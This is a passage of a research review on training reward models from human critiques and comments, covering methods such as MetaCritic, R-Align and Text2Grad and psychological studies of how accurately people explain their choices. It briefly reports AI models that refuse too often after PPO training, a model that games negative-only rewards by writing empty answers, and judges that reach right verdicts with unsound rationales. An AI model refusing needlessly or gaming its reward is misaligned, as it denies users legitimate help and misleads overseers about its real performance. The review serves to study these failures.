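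A single number also doesn't tell the reward model what its critique missed. Li and colleagues therefore replace the MetaRM with a MetaCritic, which writes a list of points that a good critique of the pair should cover. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these three groups, the bonus is proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e),

so getting a point wrong costs more than leaving it out. With two points matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 4/7, or 0.57.

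The list is especially useful when every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict. All the rewards are then 0, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. The MetaCritic shows the model which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict, and the model tries again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the old one. Li and colleagues report higher accuracy than Wang and colleagues' method on seven benchmarks. In *EnGRICH*, a larger language model turns the human critiques into the first lists, so the MetaCritic learns that model's interpretation of them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also uses a list of criteria only during training, and reinforces the parts of the model's own critique that look more convincing given the list.

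### When a different critique is a good one

All of these rewards penalize critiques that don't match the reference. In the French Revolution example that seems fair, because the model said both answers were correct when one was not. But if an answer has a false date and ignores half the question, one reader may object to the date and another to the omission. A model critique that mentions only the omission would be penalized for having no overlap with a human critique that mentions only the date.

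The evidence that overlap measures soundness comes from 49 critiques, which Wang and colleagues labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. Overlap of core points, measured by GPT-5-mini, agreed with their labels on 42 of them. With so few examples, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 73% to 93%. Wang and colleagues also used these critiques to choose among several measures, which tends to make the chosen measure look more accurate than it is. And if they had the human comments in mind while labelling, they may have judged critiques that made different points more harshly.

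The same test does show that human critiques help the checker. When GPT-5-mini judged the critiques without seeing the human ones, it agreed with the labels on only 24 of the 49. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 36 without them and 45 with them. A language model evidently misses many faults in a critique unless it has something to compare it with.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, try to do without a reference. They object that a critique can differ from the human one and still be valid, or resemble it and still contain unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, scores three things:

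- soundness, or whether the answers support the critique's claims
- coverage, or whether the critique addresses the important differences between the answers
- decision support, or whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a critique can't make up for false claims by addressing many points. Some training pairs then contrast two critiques that reach the same correct verdict but differ in quality.

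Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeCert averaged 64.1% on two benchmarks, compared with 60.9% for outcome-only training on data from the same source. This suggests that developers can improve critiques without human examples. DeCert still needs a standard, however, and a language model supplies it by deciding which differences are important. The model may decide well for ordinary questions. But if a person cares about something unusual, a critique that mentions it could score poorly on coverage, even though it would score well if compared with that person's own comment.

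### R-Align and the effect on later training

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reward. An attempt gets a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the rationale identifies the decisive reasons in a reference rationale, and 0 otherwise. In the group of four attempts above, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a lucky guess would get the same reward as a wrong verdict. This removes the incentive to guess, even on hard pairs. But when the checker rejects a valid rationale, it does more damage than in Wang and colleagues' method, which would still give that attempt a reward of 1.

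Gemini 3 Pro writes the references. For HelpSteer3, it merges the annotators' comments into one rationale. For datasets that have only labels, it is told which answer won and writes a justification, so these references may contain reasons that no annotator had.

Gemini 3 Pro also checks the rationales in the benchmark tests. By this measure, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had a flawed rationale, less than half the 26.1% that Wang and colleagues found for the same model on the same dataset. The rate evidently depends a lot on who writes the reference and how strictly the checker compares. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 5.6%, which is hard to interpret because its rationales were compared with references it had written itself. On 53 examples, its judgments as a checker agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 of 0.90), but the annotators judged whether rationales were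 consistent with the reference, not whether the reference was right.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but they think this matters little in practice because the strongest models mostly agree with the references. But language models may agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the HelpSteer3 comments into separate reasons and asked 19 models for their five most important reasons on each pair. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, so agreement with Gemini is poor evidence of agreement with people. The models didn't necessarily reason badly, since some of the human reasons they missed may be trivial or mistaken, as in the comments on the scrambling program.

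Both groups found that outcome-only training can make the reasons worse while it improves the verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave a model credit for reasons that matched human ones, with more credit for matches early in the list, and multiplied this by the outcome reward. The share of human reasons that their model recovered rose from 25% to 37%, but fell to 21% with the outcome reward alone. On creative writing, which a different group of annotators had judged, the share rose only from 24% to 25%, and fell to 17% with the outcome reward alone. The outcome-trained model had largely stopped comparing the answers, and the proportion of its reasons that praised one answer without mentioning the other rose from 18% to 62%.

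Lai and colleagues then tested whether better rationales make a reward model more useful. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with different reward models and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general conversation. Before this training it averaged 53.9. The table gives the results for reward models based on Qwen3-14B, with the first two columns measured on HelpSteer3:

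| Reward model | Accuracy | Right verdicts with a flawed rationale | Average score of the model it trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Outcome reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

With the smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7, so the outcome reward made the reward model less useful. R-Align's model had the highest average but did worse than the outcome-trained one on two of the eight benchmarks. R-Align improves verdicts less reliably. Its 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.2 points more accurate than the outcome-trained one on HelpSteer3, and in Sun and colleagues' tests it scored about the same as the outcome-only judge they had trained from the same Qwen model on other data.

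*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test is circular if the same family of judges supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. This warning applies to R-Align's rationale scores, because Gemini wrote the references for both training and testing. It applies much less to the eight benchmarks, several of which have answers that a program can check.

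Lai and colleagues also report that the share of pairs on which a reward model gives both a right verdict and a sound rationale predicts how well later training goes. On HelpSteer3 the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. This contrast depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B, which was as accurate as the others but gave flawed rationales for 59% of its right verdicts. The model trained with it got much worse during training. Without RRM-32B, the published figures for the remaining six reward models give correlations of 0.90 for the combined measure and 0.81 for accuracy, so the combined measure predicted later performance only slightly better. Checking rationales is still worthwhile because it would have exposed the one reward model that failed badly.

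## Turning a comment into local rewards or a corrected answer

Training usually uses only a reward model's final score, however carefully the model reasons about an answer. A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentences caused it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. If a summary contains one wrong date, a low score makes every sentence in it less likely, including the correct ones. These mistakes average out, but only over many summaries. A comment such as "he moved out in March, not May" can solve the problem directly because it identifies the wrong word and supplies the right one.

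### A reward for each word

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, turn comments into rewards for particular words. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads an answer, reasons about its quality, writes a short critique, and quotes the phrases that the critique praises or criticises.
2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to write the same critiques and quotations. It becomes the reward model, and its loss is −ln P(critique, quoted phrases | prompt, answer).
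3. A second Llama model writes new answers. The reward model comments on each one, and a program converts the quoted phrases into rewards.

The reward δ for a token is +1 if it belongs to a praised phrase, −1 if it belongs to a criticised one, and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the update to the model is

Σ δₜ · ∇ ln π(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens),

where π is the probability that the model gives to token yₜ, and ∇ ln π is the change to the model's parameters that would make this token more likely.

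Suppose the model summarises a Reddit post as "The roommate moved out in May. He owes two months' rent. The poster may sue." The reward model comments that the debt is right but the roommate left in March. If each word is one token, the rewards are:

| Words | Reward per word |
| --- | --- |
| The roommate moved out | 0 |
| in May | −1 |
| He | 0 |
| owes two months' rent | +1 |
| The poster may sue | 0 |

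These rewards add up to +2. Using that total as a single score for the summary would reinforce every word, including the wrong date. With separate rewards, the update makes "in May" less likely and neither reinforces nor penalizes the last sentence.

The full method is less tidy. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which replaces δ with an advantage that also counts later rewards:

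Aₜ = Σ (γλ)ˡ · (rₜ₊ₗ + γVₜ₊ₗ₊₁ − Vₜ₊ₗ), summed over l = 0, 1, 2, …

Here r is δ plus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, V is a second network's prediction of the reward still to come, and γ and λ discount later rewards. PPO then maximises the average of

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ),

where ρₜ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping this ratio discourages large changes in a single update.

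If V is 0 everywhere, γλ is 0.95 and the drift penalty is 0, "May" gets −1 for itself and +3.35 from the praise in the next sentence. Its advantage is +2.35, so the wrong date becomes more likely. V should prevent this by predicting the later praise, which then cancels out, but the rewards stay local only if V is fairly accurate.

### What the local rewards achieved

The researchers tested Text2Grad on Reddit summaries, programming problems and general questions. The "phrases only" version marks good and bad phrases without first reasoning or writing a critique.

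| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (problems solved) | Questions (AlpacaEval win rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.5 | 61.1% | 22.6% |
| PPO with one score per answer | 26.2 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Text2Grad, phrases only | 27.5 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 29.1 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording follows a human-written summary. The paper's text reports a 6.7-point lead over PPO on this measure, but its results show a lead of 2.9 points. The code column averages four test sets. GPT-4o had the results of running each program when it wrote the training critiques.

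Local rewards evidently help only if they are assigned to the right words. Without the critiques, local rewards made the model worse at programming. Labelling about 70% of all tokens, instead of a few phrases, cut the summary score to 19.6. Training with GPT-4o's judgment of every clause or block of code also did worse than ordinary PPO on summaries and code.

The comparison with PPO isn't quite fair, because PPO's reward model learned from preference pairs and Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o's feedback. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's knowledge. A further test on summaries is the most relevant to learning from people, because it replaced GPT-4o's feedback with human feedback. Text2Grad then scored 28.6, almost as high as the full method and still above PPO.

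### A reward model that writes the better answer

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, get local rewards without any comments. Their reward model takes an answer and writes out what a better one would look like. It trains on ordinary preference pairs with

loss = −ln P(preferred | prompt, rejected) − ln P(preferred | prompt, preferred).

The first term trains the model to turn a rejected answer into the preferred one, and the second trains it to leave a good answer unchanged. The paper calls this language feedback, but the only language involved is the preferred answer.

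A program then compares the reward model's text with the original answer. Each answer token before the first difference gets +1. From there on, the reward model predicts each next token given the answer so far, and the answer's actual token gets −1 if it differs from the prediction and 0 if it matches.

If the reward model changes "May" to "March" in the roommate summary and leaves everything else unchanged, the first five words get +1 each and "May" gets −1. The correct sentence about the debt gets 0 because it comes after the error. If the reward model replaces "moved out" with "left", "moved" gets −1 even though nothing is wrong with it.

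The researchers trained two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on safety conversations, dialogue summaries and Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged the outputs. On average, the new method won 76.9% of the time against PPO with an ordinary reward model. It won about 71% of the time against direct preference optimisation, and 77% against fine-tuning on the best of eight answers chosen by an ordinary reward model. It also beat PPO on news articles, although both reward models were trained only on Reddit posts.

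When Zhou and colleagues summed the token rewards into a single score, their method still beat ordinary PPO 73.5% of the time, so much of this gain doesn't come from local rewards. Local rewards mattered more in the safety conversations, where PPO taught the models to refuse too often. The smaller model's helpfulness score fell from −3.45 to −9.57 with ordinary PPO and to −9.16 with the summed rewards, but only to −4.14 with token rewards.

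The positive rewards were essential. When trained with only the negative ones, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to write nothing 86% of the time, since an empty answer contains no wrong words.

### Training on the corrected answer

A corrected answer includes the right month, March, which a reward of −1 for "May" leaves out. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, object to span-level rewards because reducing the comment to numbers again loses this kind of information.

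Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, wrote comments on 100 summaries by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The model used each comment to write 20 revisions of the summary. For each summary, the researchers picked the revision whose text embedding was closest to the comment's, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. People preferred the resulting summaries to ones by Reddit users 51% of the time. Fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries gave 44%, but the test used 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of 5 points.

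A larger study was less encouraging. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired annotators to comment on 5,000 summaries. Picking revisions by similarity no longer beat picking them at random, so the researchers asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the comment. They scored it by

R = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

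which makes every comment a small reward function for revisions of one answer. The chosen revision beat a random one 56% of the time. Simply choosing the longest would have done better, at 65%.

The annotators also wrote their own summaries, which were much better than the Reddit users'. A model fine-tuned on revisions beat these summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for one fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on unrevised summaries. The win rate rose to 50.8% when a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries from the revision-trained model. The comments and comparisons apparently provided different information.

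The original and the revision can also form a comparison, with the revision as the winner. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people mark phrases they liked or disliked and say why. A Llama model then fixed the disliked phrases one at a time, so each answer produced a chain of revisions. These are the Elo ratings from human judges after different kinds of training:

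| Training data | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1383 |
| Imitating the final revisions | 1377 |
| Ordinary pairs of answers | 1465 |
| Original and final revision | 1612 |
| Each revision and the next | 1634 |

Imitating 277 revised answers did not help, but using the same answers in comparisons helped a lot. The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant.

Nobody compares the revision with the original, so it is only assumed to be better, like an imagined trajectory in Yang and colleagues' vector space. CH-Wang and colleagues doubt that every step is an improvement, since a half-revised answer may be inconsistent. Direct preference optimisation sometimes failed completely on their step-by-step pairs.

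### Learning to do without the comment

Later work automated more of the process. *Align Anything* (2024) trained a model to write the comments, which another model used to improve its answers. By 2026, researchers had built correction into reinforcement learning.

The difficulty is that users want a good first answer. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over an attempt, a comment and a revision improves the revision but hardly changes the first attempt. They therefore train the model to give the revised answer straight away, with the advantage

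A = reward of this revision − average reward of the first attempts.

Suppose one of four first attempts is correct and all four revisions are. Subtracting the first attempts' average reward, 0.25, gives each revision an advantage of 0.75. Subtracting the revisions' average reward instead would give 0, and the model would learn nothing from four successful revisions. With the first attempts' average, a failed revision would have an advantage of −0.25, whereas Scheurer and colleagues' approach imitates good revisions and ignores failed ones. That approach did worse in both tests where Song and colleagues tried it.

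On a set of logic puzzles, the share of correct first answers rose from 37% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 80% with the method. A variant that also learns to predict the comments reached 88%. The gains on a mathematics test were much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8% with the method and 56.7% with the variant. A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the comments for a learner with 8 billion, so the learner may have benefited from the larger model's ability as well as from the method. Replacing the comments with "correct" or "incorrect" gave worse results, which shows that their content mattered.

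Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, get local credit from a comment without a reward model or a revision. Their method computes how likely the model finds each token of its own answer before and after reading the feedback. The advantage of a token is

ln(P(token | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)).

If the comment about March lowers the probability of "May" from 0.6 to 0.05, the advantage of "May" is −2.5. The method also computes advantages for tokens the model didn't write. If the probability of "March" rises from 0.2 to 0.9, its advantage is +1.5, so the model learns which month is right as well as which is wrong.

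On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO, which learns from scores alone. Imitating successful revised answers gave 42.7%. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution whenever the model had found one. After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with only the error messages and test results, and 48.3% when it also saw its own correct solutions. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well the method learns from people's comments.

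The method also depends on how well the model understands the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that learning from the model that has read the feedback makes sense only if it does better than the one that hasn't. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned less this way than with GRPO.

### Faults in the wrong place, and faults with no place

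Text2Grad's reward model often marks different words as faulty than GPT-4o does. On general questions, GPT-4o had marked only 46% of the tokens that the reward model marked as bad, and the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked. For code, where faults are easier to locate, the figures were 84% and 71%. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because human reviewers judged 82% of the annotations on general questions to be correct. People also differ about where a fault lies. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same phrases, although nobody had asked them to mark every fault.

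A comment about missing content doesn't correspond to any words in the response. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o generates a comment that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, then marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as bad phrases. Its instructions allow this because a phrase counts as bad if more important content could replace it. But training then makes two accurate phrases less likely without directly making the missing content more likely.

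*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a more dangerous example, in which a database command should delete only inactive accounts but deletes all of them because it lacks the condition "WHERE status = 'inactive'". Every word of the faulty command also belongs in the correct one, so any penalty falls on a correct word. A revision can add the missing condition. Hübotter and colleagues' method should also work, because the comment makes "WHERE" more likely at the point where the command ended too early.

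### Revisions that ignore the comment

When revising an answer, the model may not do what the comment asks. In Scheurer and colleagues' larger study, a randomly chosen revision fixed the main problem 49.6% of the time, and the revision they selected fixed it 57.4% of the time. When the model revised without seeing the comment, it fixed the problem 30.8% of the time.

People still preferred revisions written without the comment to the originals 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for randomly chosen revisions that used it. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a second try. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn partly from the comment and partly from the changes the language model tends to make when asked to improve a text.

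Newer models follow comments more often. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took complaints from real conversations with chatbots and kept those that would apply to any user. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, compared with 53% and 26% for a small Qwen model. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resist feedback even when they are not especially confident in their answers. It could not establish the cause, and the remedies it tested brought only modest gains.

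Language models are poor at spotting revisions that ignore the comment, which makes it hard to filter them out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revisions written with and without the complaint, in cases where only the one written with it had fixed the issue. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better, without showing it the complaint. It chose the one with the fix only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for the small model's. Such a filter would often discard the revisions in which the comment had made a difference.

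When the fault is clear, a better check is to show the judge the complaint and ask whether the revision resolves it. The judge's verdicts agreed well with human verdicts (a kappa of 0.81) on answers where the researchers had inserted a known error. On the real conversations, the kappa was only 0.24, so the 89% and 53% above are rough estimates too.

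## How well people's stated reasons explain their judgements

Methods that learn from people's comments assume that a stated reason shows what drove the judgement. ReCouPLe relies especially on this assumption, since a wrong reason can teach it to ignore the feature that mattered. Psychologists have tested the assumption since the 1970s and found that people can be wrong about why they chose something even when they sound sure.

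### Explanations that miss the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

People also credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns, and some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their reactions by asking what would plausibly cause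 them, much as an outsider would. Such explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating. They believed that these traits had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had affected how they judged the traits. Similarly, when a method asks annotators to judge each feature separately, an annotator who prefers an answer overall may rate it higher on every feature.

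Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often everyday explanations are wrong. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported afterwards. When they missed a swap, their explanations were as confident and detailed as the ones they gave for real choices. Some explanations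 mentioned features that only the face they were handed had, while others fitted only the face they had picked.

The effect, called choice blindness, also occurs with taste and smell. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports that people noticed no more than a third of the switches when their samples of jam or tea were swapped. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half.

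### Giving a reason can change the judgement

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who simply tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55 according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. Students who analysed their reasons agreed much less. The analysis probably drew their attention to noticeable but irrelevant features, according to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. In a second study, of 243 students' preferences for college courses, those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

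Agreement with experts is a debatable test of someone's own taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people's preferences may be better informed after they think about their reasons, but suspect that people often choose well without doing so.

There is no clear counterpart to the jam experiment in which one group explains its choices between AI answers and another only chooses. Having to explain could well make the labels either better or worse. An annotator who has to justify a choice may check a date they would otherwise have skipped, which should make the label more accurate. In Basu and colleagues' pilot, people also seemed to answer comparisons more reliably when they had to name a feature. The jam result is more worrying for matters of taste, such as the tone of a poem. Recording the choice before asking for the reason helps, but annotators who know they will have to explain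 themselves may still pick whichever answer is easier to defend.

### What people can report accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that inaccurate reports come from asking people about things they never attended to. While people work on a task, they can say what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, and saying it aloud need not change how they do the task. But people who are asked afterwards about something they didn't attend to, such as the position of the stockings they were choosing between, have to infer an answer.

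Specific reports also deserve more trust than general ones. Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone who has solved a problem and claims to have used subgoals. That claim could be a guess, but if the person immediately names subgoals that fit the solution, the report is much harder to explain without assuming that they remember using them. By the same logic, "the roommate left in March, not May" is better evidence of an annotator's reasons than "more accurate", and a comment made while reading is better evidence than one made at the end of a session.

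*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people understand their own choices. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes, each with nine listed attributes such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reported weights with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in a second and 0.57 in a third that used films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

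The researchers also paid other people to work out a participant's weights from the same 100 choices. These observers' correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't easily infer from them, and this is the information a stated reason should add when training a reward model.

However, the task made accurate reports easier. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and about half the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute. Without those people, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. The bigger difference from judging AI answers is that participants saw a table of every attribute that could matter, whereas a chatbot's answer comes with no such list. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of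 less explicit influences.

### Annotators who explain their choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness on 50 people who were comparing AI answers. Each person judged 20 pairs. For four of them, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked for a justification. This is what the 200 justifications contained, according to language models whose classifications Wu then checked:

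| Content of the justification | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Points out the swap | 9% |
| Describes the answer the person really chose | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

People missed 91% of the swaps, but their explanations can still be useful. Among justifications from people who missed the swap, 62% of those specific enough to trace described the original choice, even though a different answer was on the screen. Vague justifications may be a bigger practical problem, since a reward model can learn little from "Good response. I like it". The 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because real annotation platforms don't swap answers and many keep both in view.

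Language models can also defend choices they didn't make. Wu told 15 models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the other answer. Nine almost never accepted this claim when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only their verdict, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 51.7% of the time.

In the largest study of ordinary ratings, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 AI answers that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after accounting for its other features and the model that wrote it.

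Participants also rated how much each of seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. The better they thought the answer did on a quality, the more they tended to say that quality had mattered, with a standardised association of 0.55. Their stated reasons had almost no association with the answer's length (0.03). But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so someone could be drawn to an answer by its length, come to see it as more factual and sincerely give factuality as the reason.

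The data can't prove that this happened. Longer answers may have contained more information, and length was not among the seven qualities people could choose from. Participants also gave their reasons only after the whole conversation, and Ericsson and Simon distrust such delayed reports. When people could write freely, they showed some insight into the effect of length, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

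The ratings of reasons were quite consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between random halves of a person's conversations. They could still be inaccurate, because a person can apply the same mistaken theory every time.

### Agreement on reasons, and what they cost

Annotators who agree on labels, as in HelpSteer3, may still have different reasons, and few studies have directly measured agreement on reasons for preferring one AI answer to another. For *BiAxisBias* (2026), two people coded language models' choices and the reasons the models gave. On 80 deliberately difficult responses, the coders agreed on 92.5% of the choices and 48.7% of the reasons. On a broader sample, they agreed on 83.6% and 72.9%. The coders were interpreting the models' reasons, not giving their own, so these figures mainly show that reasons are hard to classify.

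Studies of other judgements had similar results. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another favoured different kinds of explanation. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares people with language models on ethical questions. In a case involving a stolen car, both reached the same verdict, but people considered how the excuse related to the duty, while the models focused on the theft. These differences aren't necessarily errors, since both reasons can be good.

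Written reasons also take time. Wang and colleagues found that the average justification in HelpSteer3 was 215 characters long, which takes about a minute to type at 40 words a minute. With three justifications per pair, those for the whole dataset would take roughly 2,200 hours to type.

### The cause of a choice and the standard behind it

Suppose an annotator prefers the longer of two answers because of its length but says they chose it because it is more accurate. The stated reason did not cause the choice, but it may still express a standard that the annotator endorses. If someone pointed out that the longer answer had more errors, the annotator might well switch to the shorter one.

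A model meant to predict people's ratings should learn what causes their choices, including causes they would disown. A reward model for training an AI system is supposed to reflect what people want, so it should usually learn the standards they endorse. If raters endorse accuracy but are swayed by length, a reward model that learns the cause of their choices will train the system to write longer answers whether or not they are more accurate. But people sometimes profess standards they don't really hold, and they rarely say how much of something else they would give up to meet a standard, so their choices are still needed as evidence on both points.

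"It is more accurate" also makes two claims, that accuracy matters and that this answer is more accurate. The first can be true even if the second is false. ReCouPLe assumes both are true, so if the preferred answers are longer but not more accurate, it can learn to treat length as accuracy. A reward model that checks the facts separately can use accuracy as the standard and still detect that the annotator's choice doesn't meet it.

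### When the mistakes point the same way

Systematic mistakes in people's reasons don't cancel out as random ones do. Suppose that length decides 60% of choices and accuracy decides 40%, and that 30% of the stated reasons are wrong. If people are equally likely to misreport either cause, the share of comments that mention length is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%.

Now suppose that all the mistakes come from people who were influenced by length but say "accurate". Then only 30% of comments mention length, although the error rate is the same.

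Imagine a learner that is trying to decide whether length determines 60% of choices or only 40%. It knows that 30% of reasons are wrong and assumes that the mistakes are random. It therefore expects 54% of comments to mention length in the first case and 46% in the second, so each comment shifts the odds by a factor of 54/46, or 1.17. Starting from even odds, typical comments lead it to these conclusions:

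| Mistakes | After 100 comments | After 200 comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3.6 to 1 for 60% (true) | 13 to 1 for 60% (true) |
| Systematic | 610 to 1 for 40% (false) | 370,000 to 1 for 40% (false) |

If annotators are systematically wrong about why they made their choices, more data makes the learner more confident in a false belief about what caused those choices. Knowing the error rate doesn't help unless the learner also knows which way the errors go. Comments that wrongly give accuracy as the reason for a choice may still be good evidence that annotators think accuracy should matter.

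Hiring more annotators won't make their stated reasons more accurate if they all share the same mistaken theory about what influences their judgements. Such shared theories are plausible, because the students who read about the messy crib and those who didn't had nearly the same mistaken idea of its effect.

In Wu's experiments, the pattern of mistakes also mattered when the labels, rather than the reasons, were wrong. Flipping a random 30% of labels changed a small reward model's preference on 20% of test pairs. Flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins changed it on 40%.

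If annotators share a mistaken belief about how length affects their judgements, developers can't detect it by collecting more comments. They could instead shorten the longer answer without removing any facts and see whether new annotators still prefer it.

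## How many comparisons an explanation is worth

Even a correct explanation takes time that the annotator could have spent judging another pair of answers. Researchers usually describe this trade-off in terms of sample efficiency, which is how good a model becomes for a given number of labelled examples. If a model trained on n explained pairs does as well as one trained on N plain pairs, each explained pair is worth N/n plain ones. This ratio counts only labels, and the result can be very different if we count annotators' time, the words they write, the data researchers need beforehand, or the computation.

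### What to count

In Yang, Jun and colleagues' robot study, users spent less time on comments than on comparisons, but the time one user saved would not have made up for the time needed to prepare the encoders' training data.

The choice matters less for Hancock and colleagues' classifiers, where the best saving was about 100-fold in examples and about 50-fold in annotators' time.

Labels also vary in value. In an experiment reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points. With guidelines and notes about each task, the gain was 1.1 points, and when they could also use search engines and language models, it was 3.2. An explanation may therefore be worth far fewer careful labels than hasty ones.

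### Forty comparisons for one pair with critiques

Ye and colleagues claim that one critique is worth about 40 comparisons. They append a critique to each answer before the reward model scores it. They started with 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each pair labelled by one person, and had six language models write critiques of every answer.

The comparison loss also included a margin, which was larger when the annotator rated the preferred answer much better. In this dataset, annotators rated 87% of the preferred answers only "slightly better".

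For the main comparison, the reward model was a 35-billion-parameter base model from the company Cohere. The researchers also trained it without critiques on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs, and tested every version on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench. The accuracies below combine the published results for the benchmark's four categories:

| Who wrote the critiques | Accuracy with 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs needed to match it |
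| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 62.9% | 5,000 |
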